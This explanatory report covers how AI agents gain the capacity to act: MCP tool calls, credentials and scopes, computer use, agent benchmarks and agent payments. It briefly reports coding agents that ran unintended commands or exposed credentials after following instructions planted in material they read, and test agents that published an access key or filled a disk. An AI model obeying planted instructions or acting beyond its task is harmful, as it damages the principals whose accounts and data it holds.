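# Separable implementation capacity in AI systems: tools, money, influence and the APIs that let AI act in the world

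## What is implementation capacity, and when is it separable?

*Implementation capacity* is the ability to act in the world and carry out a plan, as distinct from wanting the result, understanding the situation or deciding what to do. It is *separable* when someone can keep it apart from the rest of an agent, and so attach it to that agent, move it to another or take it away. For example, when a furniture shop delivers forty chairs, a dispatcher plans the delivery, the owner pays for it, and a courier drives the van. The van, the courier's labour and the money that pays for them are implementation capacity. The owner could hire another courier, the dispatcher could plan for another shop, and if the courier quit, the plan and the money would remain.

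In an AI system, the model can be separated from the software that carries out its instructions. A language model on its own produces text. Other software has to interpret that text as an instruction and execute it before an email is sent or an order reaches a shop. Two systems with the same model can therefore differ greatly in what they can do, and an operator can expand or restrict what a system does without changing the model.

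The word *agent* is used loosely. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) starts from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook definition of an agent as anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors, then narrows this to software systems that contain one or more AI models and take actions in an environment. More narrowly still, an *AI agent* is a system built on an AI model that pursues a task over several steps by using tools. A *tool* is a function the system can call to read from or change something outside itself. Many tools work through an *API* (application programming interface), a defined way for one program to request a service from another. *Scaffolding*, which many engineers call a harness, is the software that connects the model to its tools, memory and instructions. The *principal* is the person or organisation on whose behalf the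 agent acts. This is often the person who typed the request, but if a clerk types it for an employer, the employer is the principal.

### Four parts of an agent

The phrase "implementation capacity", in the sense that matters here, comes from Owen Cotton-Barratt and Raymond Douglas (2024), in *Decomposing Agency*, a post on the forum LessWrong. They begin with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", on which something counts as an agent if we predict it more easily by crediting it with beliefs and desires. They then name four features that they expect any effective agent to have in some form:

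- **Goals**, the things the agent acts to achieve. The shop owner wants the chairs at the customer's door.
- **Situational awareness**, an understanding of the world that bears on those goals: which bridge is closed, how many chairs fit in the van.
- **Planning capacity**, the ability to choose actions that further the goals, given the situation and the actions available.
- **Implementation capacity**, the ability to act. Somebody has to lift the chairs.

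Cotton-Barratt and Douglas suggest thinking of a source of planning capacity as a function that takes a description of a choice and a goal, and outputs a description of an action that would be somewhat effective. One can similarly think of implementation capacity as whatever turns a description of an action into a change in the world. The two remain linked because a planner has to know which actions are available. For example, a route for a van is no use to someone with a bicycle.

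A healthy adult making tea has all four features in one body, and Cotton-Barratt and Douglas call such an agent *unitary*. They claim only that agents with separate features are possible, since the features of a unitary agent may be hopelessly intertwined. Human institutions already provide examples of separation. A publicly traded firm, considered as a legal entity, has a goal and can take formal actions such as appointing a chief executive, while its board of directors does the thinking. The executor of a will plans and acts for someone who can no longer do either.

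The paper also says that its four concepts are probably not exactly right, and perception is one area where they overlap. A movable camera gathers information, but pointing it is an action. AI tools have the same ambiguity. A web search mostly adds to what a system knows, a payment function mostly adds to what it can do, and a shell (a program that runs typed commands) does both.

### Clear cases, less clear cases and tools that plan

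Cotton-Barratt and Douglas give tools and money as clear-cut examples of capacity that an agent can obtain or lose, and influence and employees as examples that are a little harder to separate. They don't argue for this ranking at length, but it is easy to explain. A van works the same way for anyone who has the key, and a banknote buys as much for its new owner as for its last. Influence consists largely of what other people think of its particular holder, so it can't simply be handed to someone else. Employees bring their own understanding and plans to the job, and may leave.

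Cotton-Barratt and Douglas contrast pure tools with what they call *agentic tools*, which do part of the thinking themselves. This second distinction is independent of the first. An email client configured only to send mail is a pure tool that supplies only implementation capacity, because someone else writes the message and chooses the recipient. Their example of an agentic tool is a voice assistant asked to book a good restaurant for a party with particular dietary needs. The user supplies the goal and the broad understanding that made dinner seem a good idea, while the assistant finds out which restaurants are open and chooses one. Much ordinary employment works the same way, as when a client gives a web designer a brief and leaves the designer to handle any problems.

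An agentic tool can be as easy to attach and detach as a plain one, but whoever attaches it takes on somebody else's planning along with the capacity, and the result depends partly on how good that planning is. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (2026) states as a design aim that tools should extend what an agent can do without taking over how it decides. It also warns that tool descriptions and outputs can become hidden channels of control. Designers therefore have to maintain the separation between deciding and doing.

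### A working test

Four questions help decide how separable a given piece of capacity is. The list is this report's own interpretation, and Cotton-Barratt and Douglas don't give one.

1. Does the capacity have a defined interface, so that a newcomer can tell how to use it?
2. Does it work for any holder?
3. Can one holder transfer it to another?
4. Can someone withdraw it while the agent survives?

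| | Defined interface | Works for any holder | Transferable | Agent survives withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email account | Yes | Mostly: anyone with the credential can send, but recipients respond to the name | Yes, by handing over the credential | Yes |
| Bank balance | Yes | Mostly, if the bank accepts the holder | Yes | Yes, though plans that need purchases stop |
| Reputation | No | No | Barely: an endorsement lends a little of it | Usually |
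| Workforce | Partly: contracts and job descriptions | Partly: staff may refuse a new employer | Partly: contracts move more easily than loyalty | Only if the staff did not also do the planning |

A credential is a key, token or password that proves to a service that a request is authorised. The email account is easy to separate from its owner because the service checks the credential and lets anyone with a valid one send messages. The separation is incomplete, though, because part of the account's apparent capacity comes from the owner's reputation. People respond differently to a message from a colleague they know than to the same message from a stranger.

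The last question helps us avoid counting part of the agent itself as its capacity. If a firm's staff make all its decisions, the firm can't decide anything after dismissing them. But an AI agent that loses its email account can still plan as well as before. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term *action space* for everything an agent can reach: its tools, its permissions and the systems it can communicate with. Where capacity is separable, an operator can change the action space without changing the model.

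### Where does the agent end?

Money passes the test easily, but it makes the agent's boundary harder to draw. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas point out in a footnote that money is a particularly flexible form of capacity, but that using it generally means trading with some other system. It is then unclear whether a paid courier, for example, is part of the agent. They raise the possibility of drawing the boundary widely enough to include everyone the money employs and treating the whole as one highly divided agent, but they leave the question open.

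The choice of boundary changes what one measures. If the boundary is narrow, the shop owner's capacity is a bank balance, and the courier is part of the environment. If it is wide, the capacity includes driving skills that the owner lacks, but the enlarged agent also includes the courier's private aims and exists only until the chairs arrive. The wide boundary seems better for asking how much a plan could accomplish, while the narrow one is more useful for asking what a bank could stop by freezing an account.

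*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues similarly, in general terms, that an observer must commit to a frame before calling something an agent. The frame consists of a boundary between inside and outside, a reference for judging whether the system causes its own actions, a principle for telling whether it pursues a goal, and a view of which changes in behaviour count as adaptation. Nearly all agents have many plausible boundaries, and important quantities depend on which one the observer chooses. If that is right, no further fact about the courier will settle the question.

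One reader of *Decomposing Agency* proposed a firmer criterion, drawn from active inference, that an agent is a boundary that persists. The boundary is a layer of states (a "Markov blanket") such that, once the layer is known, the inside and the outside carry no further information about each other. This criterion would probably place the courier outside the shop, since he goes on much as before when the job is over. Other readers were unconvinced. One looked for the promised mathematics and found a single example that did not obviously generalise, and another suspected that a black hole would qualify as an agent. The proposer also granted that the theory need not fit systems that humans build and maintain, which limits its use for present AI.

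Employees are agents in their own right, but Cotton-Barratt and Douglas say it often makes sense to regard an employee as sophisticated implementation capacity that happens to include some local planning and awareness. Dennett's stance suggests that this works when we can predict the outcome without considering the employee's own goals. If the courier detours round a closed bridge, we can still predict from the owner's plan where the chairs will end up, so treating him as capacity loses little. If he might sell the chairs, or refuse the job because he thinks they are stolen, we have to consider his goals too. The same applies to software, where one AI agent may work for another. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* notes that in systems made up of several agents, the user of one agent is commonly another, as when a general chatbot calls on one with specialised medical knowledge.

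If the boundary is drawn widely enough, the capacity belongs to a whole society, which is roughly how Eric Drexler uses the phrase. In *The Platform*, "general implementation capacity" is the human ability to achieve broad goals by designing, developing, producing, deploying and adapting complex systems at scale. *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, his later synthesis, treats intelligence as a resource that provides implementation capacity. Drexler's workflow begins with design, including comparing alternatives, which Cotton-Barratt and Douglas would count as planning. It also makes little sense to ask whether a society's general ability to build things could pass to a new holder. The two uses are still related. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas credit Drexler's work as a major inspiration, and he too separates planning from action. In his scheme, AI systems propose competing plans, humans choose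 among them with advice from AI, and specialised systems carry out bounded tasks.

### Do freely combined parts work as well?

A reader's comment on *Decomposing Agency* raises probably the most serious objection to the scheme. The reader argued that capable agents make plans in order to learn more, and carrying out those plans takes action, so awareness depends on both goals and capacity. The reader allowed that the parts need not sit in one subsystem, but thought arbitrary mixtures should work less well than parts adapted to each other, though it was hard to say how much less. About a year after publication, one of the post's two authors was content with it but conceded that it raised far more questions than it answered, and reported no great progress on answering them since.

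Engineers have since measured part of this by running the same model in different harnesses. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) describes a harness as a procedure that calls a fixed model repeatedly, keeps track of state, and chooses later queries based on earlier answers. It argues that a model able to perform every step may still be unable to represent the whole computation. Some of an agent's planning may therefore happen in the harness, which makes the line between planner and connector less clear than the four-part division implies.

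The most striking figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which reports results on a benchmark of unfamiliar turn-based games. At its maximum reasoning setting, OpenAI's model scored 62.7% in a harness common to all providers and 98.6% in one that used context-management features OpenAI had designed for the model. At the low setting, the scores were 17.5% and 98.0%. The fit between model and harness clearly mattered, but the games were the same under both harnesses, and the difference lay in how the model's earlier reasoning carried over from one request to the next. The results are therefore strong evidence that planning and memory work better when fitted together, but much weaker evidence about the capacity to act.

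In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran five models in each of four harnesses on three benchmarks and added two vendors' own pairings of model and harness, for 66 configurations in all. On 63 hard command-line tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 solved 36 and GPT-6 Astra solved 31 in a harness called OpenHands. In a sparser harness called PI, Claude solved 19 and GPT solved 38. These counts come from one run per task, so Claude's five-task lead in OpenHands could be luck, but GPT's nineteen-task lead in PI is much harder to attribute to chance.

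A model does not always perform best in its own vendor's harness. Claude Code was Claude's best harness on two benchmarks, by 3.50 and 1.14 points, but scored 7.94 points below OpenHands on the third. OpenAI's Codex never gave GPT its highest score. Models also differ in how much their performance depends on the harness. *PolyWorkBench* (2026), a benchmark of long multilingual office tasks, reports that Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded on 92.3% of first attempts in Claude Code and 69.8% in Codex, while GLM-5.1's success rate varied by no more than one percentage point across four harnesses.

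Training probably explains part of this. *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness* (2026) describes a web agent trained under one harness. The researchers then reversed the order of its input fields without changing their contents. A comparison with the model's weights frozen would have led them to reject the new layout. By contrast, the report on *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), a developer's account of its own product, claims that the model transfers well across harnesses and credits training data with varied tool formats. *HarnessX* (2026) argues for training model and harness in the same loop, because a model never exercises abilities that its harness doesn't call on. Training them together may produce better agents, but it may also make the model and harness harder to swap.

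None of this makes capacity inseparable. A model usually still works in an unfamiliar harness, though less well, and command-line tests provide little evidence about money or influence. But the objection does show that a model can have a capacity without being able to use it. Li and colleagues describe a run in which the model Kimi K3 finished designing a repair to a payments program, then issued the same malformed edit request four times. The harness, OpenHands, stops a run after repeated identical failures, so it ended the attempt with no code written. The same design passed in two other harnesses.

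## How does a model's text become an email, a program run or an order?

The Kimi K3 run ended because of a malformed *tool call*. A tool call is structured output in which a model names a tool and its inputs. Other software then executes the call. Without tools, a person has to carry out the steps. Granados (2026), in *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, describes the model listing the steps while "you become its hands", opening the calendar, finding the document and sending the email.

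The examples below follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic released in November 2024 for offering tools to AI systems. Its specification is public and covers most of the path from text to action. An *MCP server* is a program that offers tools, and an *MCP client* is the part of the scaffolding that sends requests to the server.

### One email, step by step

Suppose the furniture shop connects an AI agent to its email account, and the owner types an instruction to tell a hotel when its forty chairs will arrive. Before the model can do anything useful, the scaffolding has to add a description of the available tools to its input. This invented example has only one:

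```json
{
  "name": "send_email",
  "description": "Send one email from the shop's account.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "to": { "type": "string" },
      "subject": { "type": "string" },
      "body": { "type": "string" }
    },
    "required": ["to", "subject", "body"]
  }
}
```

The description is ordinary prose and is the model's main clue to when to use the tool. The input schema lists the fields that a call must contain and the type of each. The *Tools* section of the Model Context Protocol specification (2026) requires a schema even for a tool that takes no inputs.

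The model then generates text that names the tool and fills in the fields. The client wraps that text in a request:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "send_email",
    "arguments": {
      "to": "purchasing@hotel.example",
      "subject": "Your forty chairs",
      "body": "Our van will arrive on Thursday between 9 and 11."
    }
  }
}
```

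A real request has a few more fields that identify the client and the protocol version. The request is a string of characters that the owner could have typed in a text editor, and no email exists yet.

The scaffolding then checks permission, and can forward the request, block it, or show it to the owner and wait for an answer. The MCP specification recommends that a person always be able to deny a tool call, and that the client display the inputs before sending them. Both recommendations use the word "SHOULD", which in technical standards allows exceptions, so an application can conform to MCP without ever asking a person for approval.

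If the request passes, the client sends it to the mail server with an access token, the credential that proves the shop has authorised the client. The model didn't write the token and doesn't need to see it. The server checks the token and the inputs, then hands the message to the mail system, which sends the email.

The server then returns a result, such as a line of text confirming that the message was sent. The client adds the result to the model's input and runs the model again. The model's next output may be another tool call or a reply to the owner. This repeats until the model stops calling tools or the scaffolding ends the run.

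Errors come back by the same path. If the model names a tool that doesn't exist, the server returns a protocol error, which, according to the specification, is less likely to help the model recover. If the tool exists but the inputs are invalid, such as a departure date in the past, the server returns an explanation that the client should pass to the model so it can correct the request and try again.

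A server can also pause a call to ask the client for more input. In Model Context Protocol (2026), the post that announced the current version, the database company Supabase gives two uses for this: confirming the cost of a new project before creating it and confirming a query that would delete data. The client answers by repeating the original call with the reply attached. In the specification's example, that reply contains the word "accept" and the requested content, so the server relies on the client to have asked someone.

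### Where the power to act lies

The model produced only text throughout. The email went out because the mail server was connected to a mail system and the client held a valid token. Without the token, the same request would have returned an error. An order for timber would work the same way, but with a purchasing tool instead of the mail tool, and with a payment credential as well. For a program run, the tool's input is the program, which other software executes.

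This is why the same model can have a large action space in one deployment and none in another. With MCP, the action space can also vary within one deployment, because a server may return a different list of tools depending on the request's permissions. A junior clerk and the owner could use the same agent and server, but the server might leave the tool that issues refunds off the clerk's list.

The model's text still matters because, within the limits set by the credential, it determines who receives the message and what it says. For example, a token that permits one email to a hotel will usually permit it even if the email is insulting. A chatbot without tools can also affect the world if its user follows its advice, though the capacity to act then belongs to the user.

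The software that carries out a model's commands can greatly affect performance, even when the model stays the same. *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, by Laurente-Ticong, reports tests by Robocurve in which OpenAI's Astra directed physical robot arms to stand three bottles upright. With the original control software, Astra succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts. Researchers then gave it tools that could adjust movement speeds and send several commands without waiting for another model response. With these tools, it succeeded in 10 of 10 attempts, the median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4, and the average processing cost fell from $164.34 to $12.72. Ten attempts are too few to measure the success rate precisely.

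### How a client connects to an MCP server

The current version of MCP dates from 28 July 2026. Model Context Protocol's *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (November 2026) schedules the next version for 30 March 2027.

In earlier versions of the Model Context Protocol, client and server began with a handshake and then kept a session open. The protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists the removal of both. Each request now includes the protocol version and the client's capabilities, so any copy of the server can answer it. A client can optionally send a discovery request to learn the server's capabilities in advance.

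The client sends a `tools/list` request to find out which tools are available. The server returns each tool's name, description and input schema, along with how long the client may keep the list before asking again. The list can change, and a server can notify clients that have subscribed to changes. An agent's action space can therefore grow or shrink mid-task because the company running a server added or removed a tool, even if the agent's operator did nothing.

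Removing sessions also means the model has to keep track of some information itself. If an agent is filling a shopping basket, the server creates the basket and returns an identifier, which the model has to include in each later call. According to the specification, a server that checks credentials should use this identifier only to name the basket, not to grant access to it. The server should check the caller's authority on every call. If a server doesn't check credentials, anyone who knows the identifier can use the basket.

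Authorisation is optional in MCP. For servers that require it and communicate over the web, Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) builds on OAuth, the standard behind the familiar web page that asks whether one service may use your account on another. The steps, somewhat simplified, are these:

1. The client sends a request without a token. The server rejects it and says where to find the authorisation server, the system that issues tokens for it.
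2. The client opens a browser page on the authorisation server. Its request names the MCP server it wants to use and the permissions it needs.
3. The user approves, and the authorisation server sends the browser back to the client with a code.
4. The client exchanges the code for an access token.
5. The client includes the token in every later request to the MCP server.

Each token is issued for one MCP server, and other servers must reject it, so a leaked token for the mail server shouldn't give access to the shop's file store. But these are bearer tokens, which work for whoever presents them, so a thief can use one just as well as the shop can. By the working test in the previous section, this makes them about as separable as capacity can be.

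Servers that run on the user's own machine generally skip these steps and take their credentials from the machine's settings. This is convenient, but it weakens the separation between the model and the credentials, because an agent that can also run commands on that machine may be able to read credentials it was supposed to use only through a tool.

MCP also does little to verify who runs a server. The Model Context Protocol developer documentation describes the name a server gives for itself as "self-reported and unverified". Clients must also distrust a tool's annotations, which are its developer's notes on how it behaves, unless they already trust the server, because a dishonest operator could describe a harmful tool as harmless.

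### Permission to read mail and permission to send it

A *scope* is a named permission that comes with a token. MCP's own examples are `files:read` and `files:write`. A mail service might similarly define one scope for reading mail and another for sending it. (The names and details vary between services.)

The reading scope lets the shop's agent find out that the hotel has moved its delivery date, but the agent can't reply unless it also has the sending scope. If it had only the sending scope, it could write to anyone in the shop's name but couldn't see whether they answered. In the terms of the previous section, reading mostly adds to situational awareness and sending mostly adds to implementation capacity. Having both scopes is riskier than having either alone, because the agent can then copy private correspondence to an outsider.

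But reading can be as risky as writing. Many services email sign-in codes and password-reset links, so an agent that can read the shop's inbox may be able to get into other accounts, even though its scope includes no write permission.

Scopes are also fairly coarse. Permission to send email normally covers both a note to one customer and a thousand notes to strangers. An operator who wants a tighter limit can build it into the tool, for instance by having the server accept only addresses already in the customer list. The operator can also put a gateway between client and server. MCP now puts the tool's name in the header of each request, so a gateway can block `send_email` and allow a read-only tool without reading the body of the request.

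When an agent attempts something its token doesn't cover, the server should reply that the scope is insufficient and name the scope required. The client can then ask the user for more permission. The specification recommends requesting only the scopes an operation requires, but also including all the scopes the client requested before, so that the agent doesn't lose access it still needs. A long-running agent will therefore probably accumulate permissions. For example, if the shop's agent needs to send mail once in March, it might still be able to send mail in October.

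Cui, Ding and Bi (2026) point out in *Structure-Aware Transformers for Hierarchical Authorization in Personal AI Agents* that reviewing each of an agent's requests takes time, while approving everything exposes the user to privacy and security risks. They propose predicting which permissions a given user would grant and offering those as a batch. Their model accounts for dependencies between permissions. Permission to place an order, for example, requires permission to add items to the basket and to use the credit card details.

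The model estimates the probability that the user would allow an action if its prerequisites were already allowed, then multiplies this by the probability of each prerequisite. Suppose a user would allow basket access with probability 0.9, card access with probability 0.4, and an order with probability 0.5 if both were already allowed. The estimate for the order is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.4, or 0.18. Because of the multiplication, the estimate for an order can never be higher than the estimate for the card access it needs. The result is exact only if the two prerequisites are independent. If everyone who allowed card access also allowed basket access, the correct probability would be 0.20.

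Cui and colleagues report strong predictions on simulated data, AI-generated profiles and real users' decisions. But predicting that someone would approve an action is different from getting their approval, and a user who accepts a batch without reading it is more or less approving everything again. Approval is a harder problem when no user is present. A draft extension for file transfers, which the Model Context Protocol project described in November, has the application get the user's approval before sending a file, but leaves the decision to the agent's policy if there is no user to ask.

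### APIs, code and the screen

The email example used a tool built for the purpose. An agent can also write and run code, or operate a screen, mouse, keyboard or browser as a person would (*computer use*). In computer use, the software sends the model a screenshot, the model outputs an action such as a click at particular coordinates, and the software performs it and takes another screenshot. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) describes this setup in one widely used benchmark, where a run ends when the agent finishes, an application crashes or the agent reaches a step limit.

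| | API or MCP server | Running code | Computer use |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can reach | Functions the service's developers chose to offer | Files, programs, networks and credentials available on the machine | Almost anything a person could do with the same screen and accounts |
| How precisely one can limit it | By tool, scope and input | By controlling the machine's files and network access | Mostly by account and by machine |
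| Cost in steps | Often one call per action | One script can replace hundreds of actions | Several actions for one result |
| How it tends to fail | Missing functions, wrong inputs | Bugs that run without an error, damage beyond the task | Missed clicks, changes on the screen, unnoticed information |

The agent can send the shop's email with one API call. To send it through the screen, the agent has to open the mail page, click to start a message, fill in three fields, click to send and look for the confirmation. If the shop wants to write to four hundred customers, a short script can send all the messages in one run, but a mistake in the script could make every message wrong.

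Computer use has one main advantage, which is that it needs no cooperation from whoever built the software. An agent can use an old booking system with no API if it can see the screen and click on it. But this also makes computer use hard to restrict. A gateway can recognise a call to `send_email`, whereas a click that sends a message and a click that deletes one may differ only in their coordinates. The operator can give the agent an account with fewer rights, or a separate machine, but usually can't approve each click in advance based on what it will do.

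*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) also notes that an agent can identify the right button on a phone screen and still fail because its click is slightly out of position. In *OSWorld-Pro*, Dong (2026) found that click mistakes and irrelevant actions were among the main ways agents went wrong.

Code can go wrong in more damaging ways. Cui and colleagues cite reports of coding agents that ran unintended commands, changed critical files, or exposed credentials because their permissions were too broad or someone had planted instructions in material they read. The usual protection is a sandbox, an isolated environment with restricted access to files and networks. A sandbox limits what a program can touch but doesn't check whether the program is correct, so a faulty script can still ruin a customer database stored inside it.

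In practice, the three routes overlap. The agent in *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) clicks and types through an MCP server inside a virtual machine, and runs shell commands on the same machine. Even an agent confined to the screen may be able to open a terminal. In Yuan and colleagues' benchmark *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), agents saw the desktop only through screenshots, but 24.7% of their actions were terminal commands, compared with 27.4% that were clicks. An operator who grants computer use has therefore probably granted code execution too, unless someone has removed the means to run code.

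*OSWorld 2.0* also suggests that working through code takes fewer tool calls than working through the screen. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 put 78% of its effort into code, APIs and file operations, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 split its effort evenly between these methods and the screen. Their partial scores were almost the same, but GPT-5.5 averaged 150 tool calls per task and Claude, which made one call at a time, averaged 318. The models differ in other ways, so their use of code may not explain the whole gap. GPT-5.5 also did worse when an important requirement appeared only on the screen, which is a risk of bypassing the interface.

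### How often do agents finish the work?

*OSWorld 2.0* is the most informative test of this, because its 108 tasks resemble office work. In one expense-claim task, the agent has to follow a guideline, find receipts in an email account, match them to bank records, recover the employee's details from an old report, and deal with a new email that arrives while it is working. The median task takes a person about 1.6 hours. The benchmark checks an average of 27 points per task and reports both the share of tasks completed in full and the average partial score.

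Claude Opus 4.8 did best, completing 20.6% of tasks with a partial score of 54.8%. GPT-5.5 completed 13.0%. Each attempt cost about $72 for Claude and about $25 for GPT-5.5. Dividing by the completion rates gives roughly $350 per finished task for Claude and just under $200 for GPT-5.5, excluding the cost of paying a person to check which tasks were finished.

On older tests with shorter tasks, the same generation of models seemed close to solving the problem. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on a version of the original OSWorld, where tasks take a person about two minutes and an agent about 30 steps. Some of the difference comes from the number of steps. An agent that gets each step right 99.5% of the time and never repairs a mistake will complete 86% of 30-step tasks but only 20% of 318-step tasks. This is only an illustration, because real steps aren't independent and some mistakes can be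 repaired. But the agents in *OSWorld 2.0* spent less than 7% of their effort on recovery and repair, and no model in the comparison completed any of the longest tasks, those over 163 minutes.

According to the benchmark paper, most of the failures came from problems other than basic clicking or coding. The agents forgot requirements, missed messages that arrived partway through, guessed when they should have asked the user, and didn't check their work. Most of these are failures of awareness and planning. The agents had enough implementation capacity to fill in the expense form, but they didn't understand well enough what belonged in it.

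An agent can also cause damage while making progress on a task. One agent uploaded a software project but also published an access key left in the project's files. Another noticed that the machine had about 398 MB of disk space left, then downloaded 372 MB of audio and filled the disk. These were test environments, but in a real company the published key would give anyone who found it new implementation capacity.

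Later scores are much higher but easy to misread. OpenAI reports 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra on OSWorld 2.0, at about 40 minutes per task, and 65.7% for its earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, at about 75 minutes. The benchmark tracker Steel.dev describes the 72.6% as a self-reported partial score on a subset of the tasks, using an August version of the benchmark. It lists 70.6% for Claude Opus 5, also partial and self-reported. The comparable June figure is therefore 54.8%, not 20.6%, and even that comparison is rough because the tasks aren't the same.

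A partial score only sets an upper limit on the rate of full completion. An average of 72.6% could mean that Astra finished 72.6% of the tasks and made no progress on the rest, or that it got almost three-quarters of the way through every task and finished none. The completion rate is presumably somewhere in between, but the June results show that one can't infer it from the average. GPT-5.5 had a slightly higher partial score than Claude Opus 4.7 in its better configuration, 49.5% against 48.9%, but completed fewer tasks, 13.0% against 18.2%. The official leaderboard doesn't resolve the question, since it had not changed between 25 June and early September, according to Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026).

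Other tests suggest that current agents are useful but unreliable. Dong divided more than 300 desktop tasks into over 2,800 smaller goals, on which Claude Opus 5 scored 75.7%, compared with 83.4% on OSWorld. According to Snorkel AI's *Computer Use*, a page of benchmark rankings, the best agents solve 65.8% of the tasks in a command-line software test. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the best pass rate, 46.9%, on Agents' Last Exam, a set of professional tasks in which agents can use both the screen and the command line.

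For phones, *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* reports that specialised agents have nearly saturated the AndroidWorld benchmark, at least on its simpler tasks within one app. Longer tasks are harder for agents. Ellis (2026), in *OS-Omni Benchmarks AI Agents on Cross-Platform Long-Horizon Tasks*, describes a November benchmark covering iPhones, Android phones, desktops and the web, and reports significant gaps between agents and people. All of these tests have the agent work through a screen, so they provide little evidence about whether it could, for example, handle a telephone call with the hotel.

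A single success rate also doesn't show how consistent an agent is, which matters to anyone who wants to give it unsupervised access to an email account. On a test of questions about real spreadsheets and reports, OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). If the attempts were independent, its average on a single attempt could have been as high as 91%. Someone who tried the agent once on each question might then see nine right answers in ten and not notice that it would get more than a third of the questions wrong at least once in five tries.

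## How can an AI system hold and spend money?

Money is the most flexible form of implementation capacity because an agent can use it to get anything that someone is willing to sell, whereas an email account only lets it read and send email. If the furniture shop gives its agent $500, the agent can buy timber, hire a courier or rent a van, and the owner doesn't have to choose between these in advance.

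Money can also buy an agent capacities other than implementation capacity. According to Grigera Naón (2026), in *AI agents are on a shopping spree*, developers now give agents budgets they can spend on up-to-date information, help from a more capable AI model, or a tool that checks code for security flaws. In Cotton-Barratt and Douglas's terms, the information adds to situational awareness, and the better model adds to planning capacity. An agent that runs on a cheap model can therefore pay a few dollars for a better model to plan the hard parts of a task.

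An agent can spend money only if a seller is willing to deal with it. Amazon has blocked Meta's Muse agent from its retail site, according to Digiday's *Welcome to the agentic commerce quarter* (2026), so the agent cannot spend a user's money there. In the arrangements described below, the money comes from the principal, although an agent may also earn some.

### Ownership, control and permission

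Saying that an agent "has" money can mean that the agent owns the money, can transfer it, or is allowed to spend some of it.

An AI system is not a legal person, so it can't own money. The money in "the agent's wallet" belongs to a person or an organisation. Anyone with the card details, or with the private key that authorises transfers from a cryptocurrency wallet, can usually control the money, whether or not they own it. Permission to spend it depends on what the principal has agreed to, such as "up to $200, on timber, this week".

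Suppose the shop's owner gives the agent a card with a $5,000 limit and tells it to spend no more than $200. The agent has permission to spend $200 but controls $5,000. If it orders $900 of oak by mistake, the payment will probably go through, because the card network has no record of the instruction. The other $4,800 is safe only as long as the agent understands and follows the instruction. Much recent work on payments for agents tries to remove this difference between permission and control by building the owner's spending limit into the credential.

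Ownership can be hard to establish even when control is clear. On a blockchain, the shared public ledger that records cryptocurrency transfers, anyone can see an address spend money without knowing who owns it. Public registries let people declare that they own an agent's address. But most participants don't make a declaration, and nobody verifies the ones that are made, according to *Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026), an analysis for the blockchain analytics company TRM Labs.

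### Who is bound by the purchase?

American law addressed automated buying long before language models could buy things. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, a model law that almost every US state has adopted, uses the term *electronic agent* for a program that initiates actions or responds to messages without a person reviewing them. Section 14 allows two such programs to form a contract even if no person knew the terms. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 adds that a contract isn't invalid merely because an electronic agent helped form it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person to be bound.

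The drafters' commentary on the 1999 Act treats the program as a tool of whoever uses it, so the shop, not the agent, normally owes the timber merchant for the oak. The commentary also anticipates software that can learn and act autonomously, and leaves courts to adapt the definition if such software is developed.

Section 10 of the Act offers some relief for mistakes, mainly to people dealing with someone else's program. If a customer mistypes a number while ordering from a shop's program, and the program gives no chance to correct it, the customer can sometimes undo the order. The section doesn't give the shop the same right when its own program makes the mistake.

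Credit card law may not help the owner much either. The Truth in Lending Act caps a cardholder's liability for unauthorised credit card use at $50, but it counts a use as unauthorised only if the user had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder got no benefit. An owner who gave the agent the card and keeps the oak would probably struggle to show that the purchase was unauthorised.

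Singapore's leading case is *Quoine v B2C2*, which the Court of Appeal decided in 2020. After a fault on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange, B2C2's trading program sold ether at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades and argued that they rested on an obvious mistake. The majority ruled for B2C2. Because the program was deterministic, they asked what its programmer had known and intended, and found that the programmer hadn't known of a mistake that would undo the contracts. That test is harder to apply to a language model, because its developer doesn't fix its response to each situation in advance.

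These rules mostly concern the buyer and the seller. Whether the seller can recover its loss from the company that supplied the agent depends largely on their contract. Visa, in a summary of research it commissioned from the data company Artemis, lists the user, the platform that ran the agent, the model's developer and the merchant as parties that might be blamed, and suggests that clear precedents may not exist yet. Visa has a business interest in the answer.

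### Four ways to give an agent money

The simplest way for an AI system to spend money is with a card stored in a browser. Through computer use, an agent can visit a shop's website, fill a basket and let the browser enter the card details. The merchant may see only an ordinary customer, and the payment doesn't record what the owner wanted. Some retailers now add their own limits. Walmart, for example, lets customers cap an agent's spending at $50, $100 or $200, according to Digiday.

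A *tokenised* card replaces the real card number with a substitute that works only under certain conditions, such as on one phone or with one merchant. Phone payments already use this method, and Mastercard extended it to AI agents in April 2025 with a service called Agent Pay. It later added Verifiable Intent, which records what the consumer authorised so that the merchant and others can check it. The Paypers' *Mastercard, Antom test AI agent payments* describes a live test in which an agent bought a cup of coffee based on an instruction the consumer had recorded in advance.

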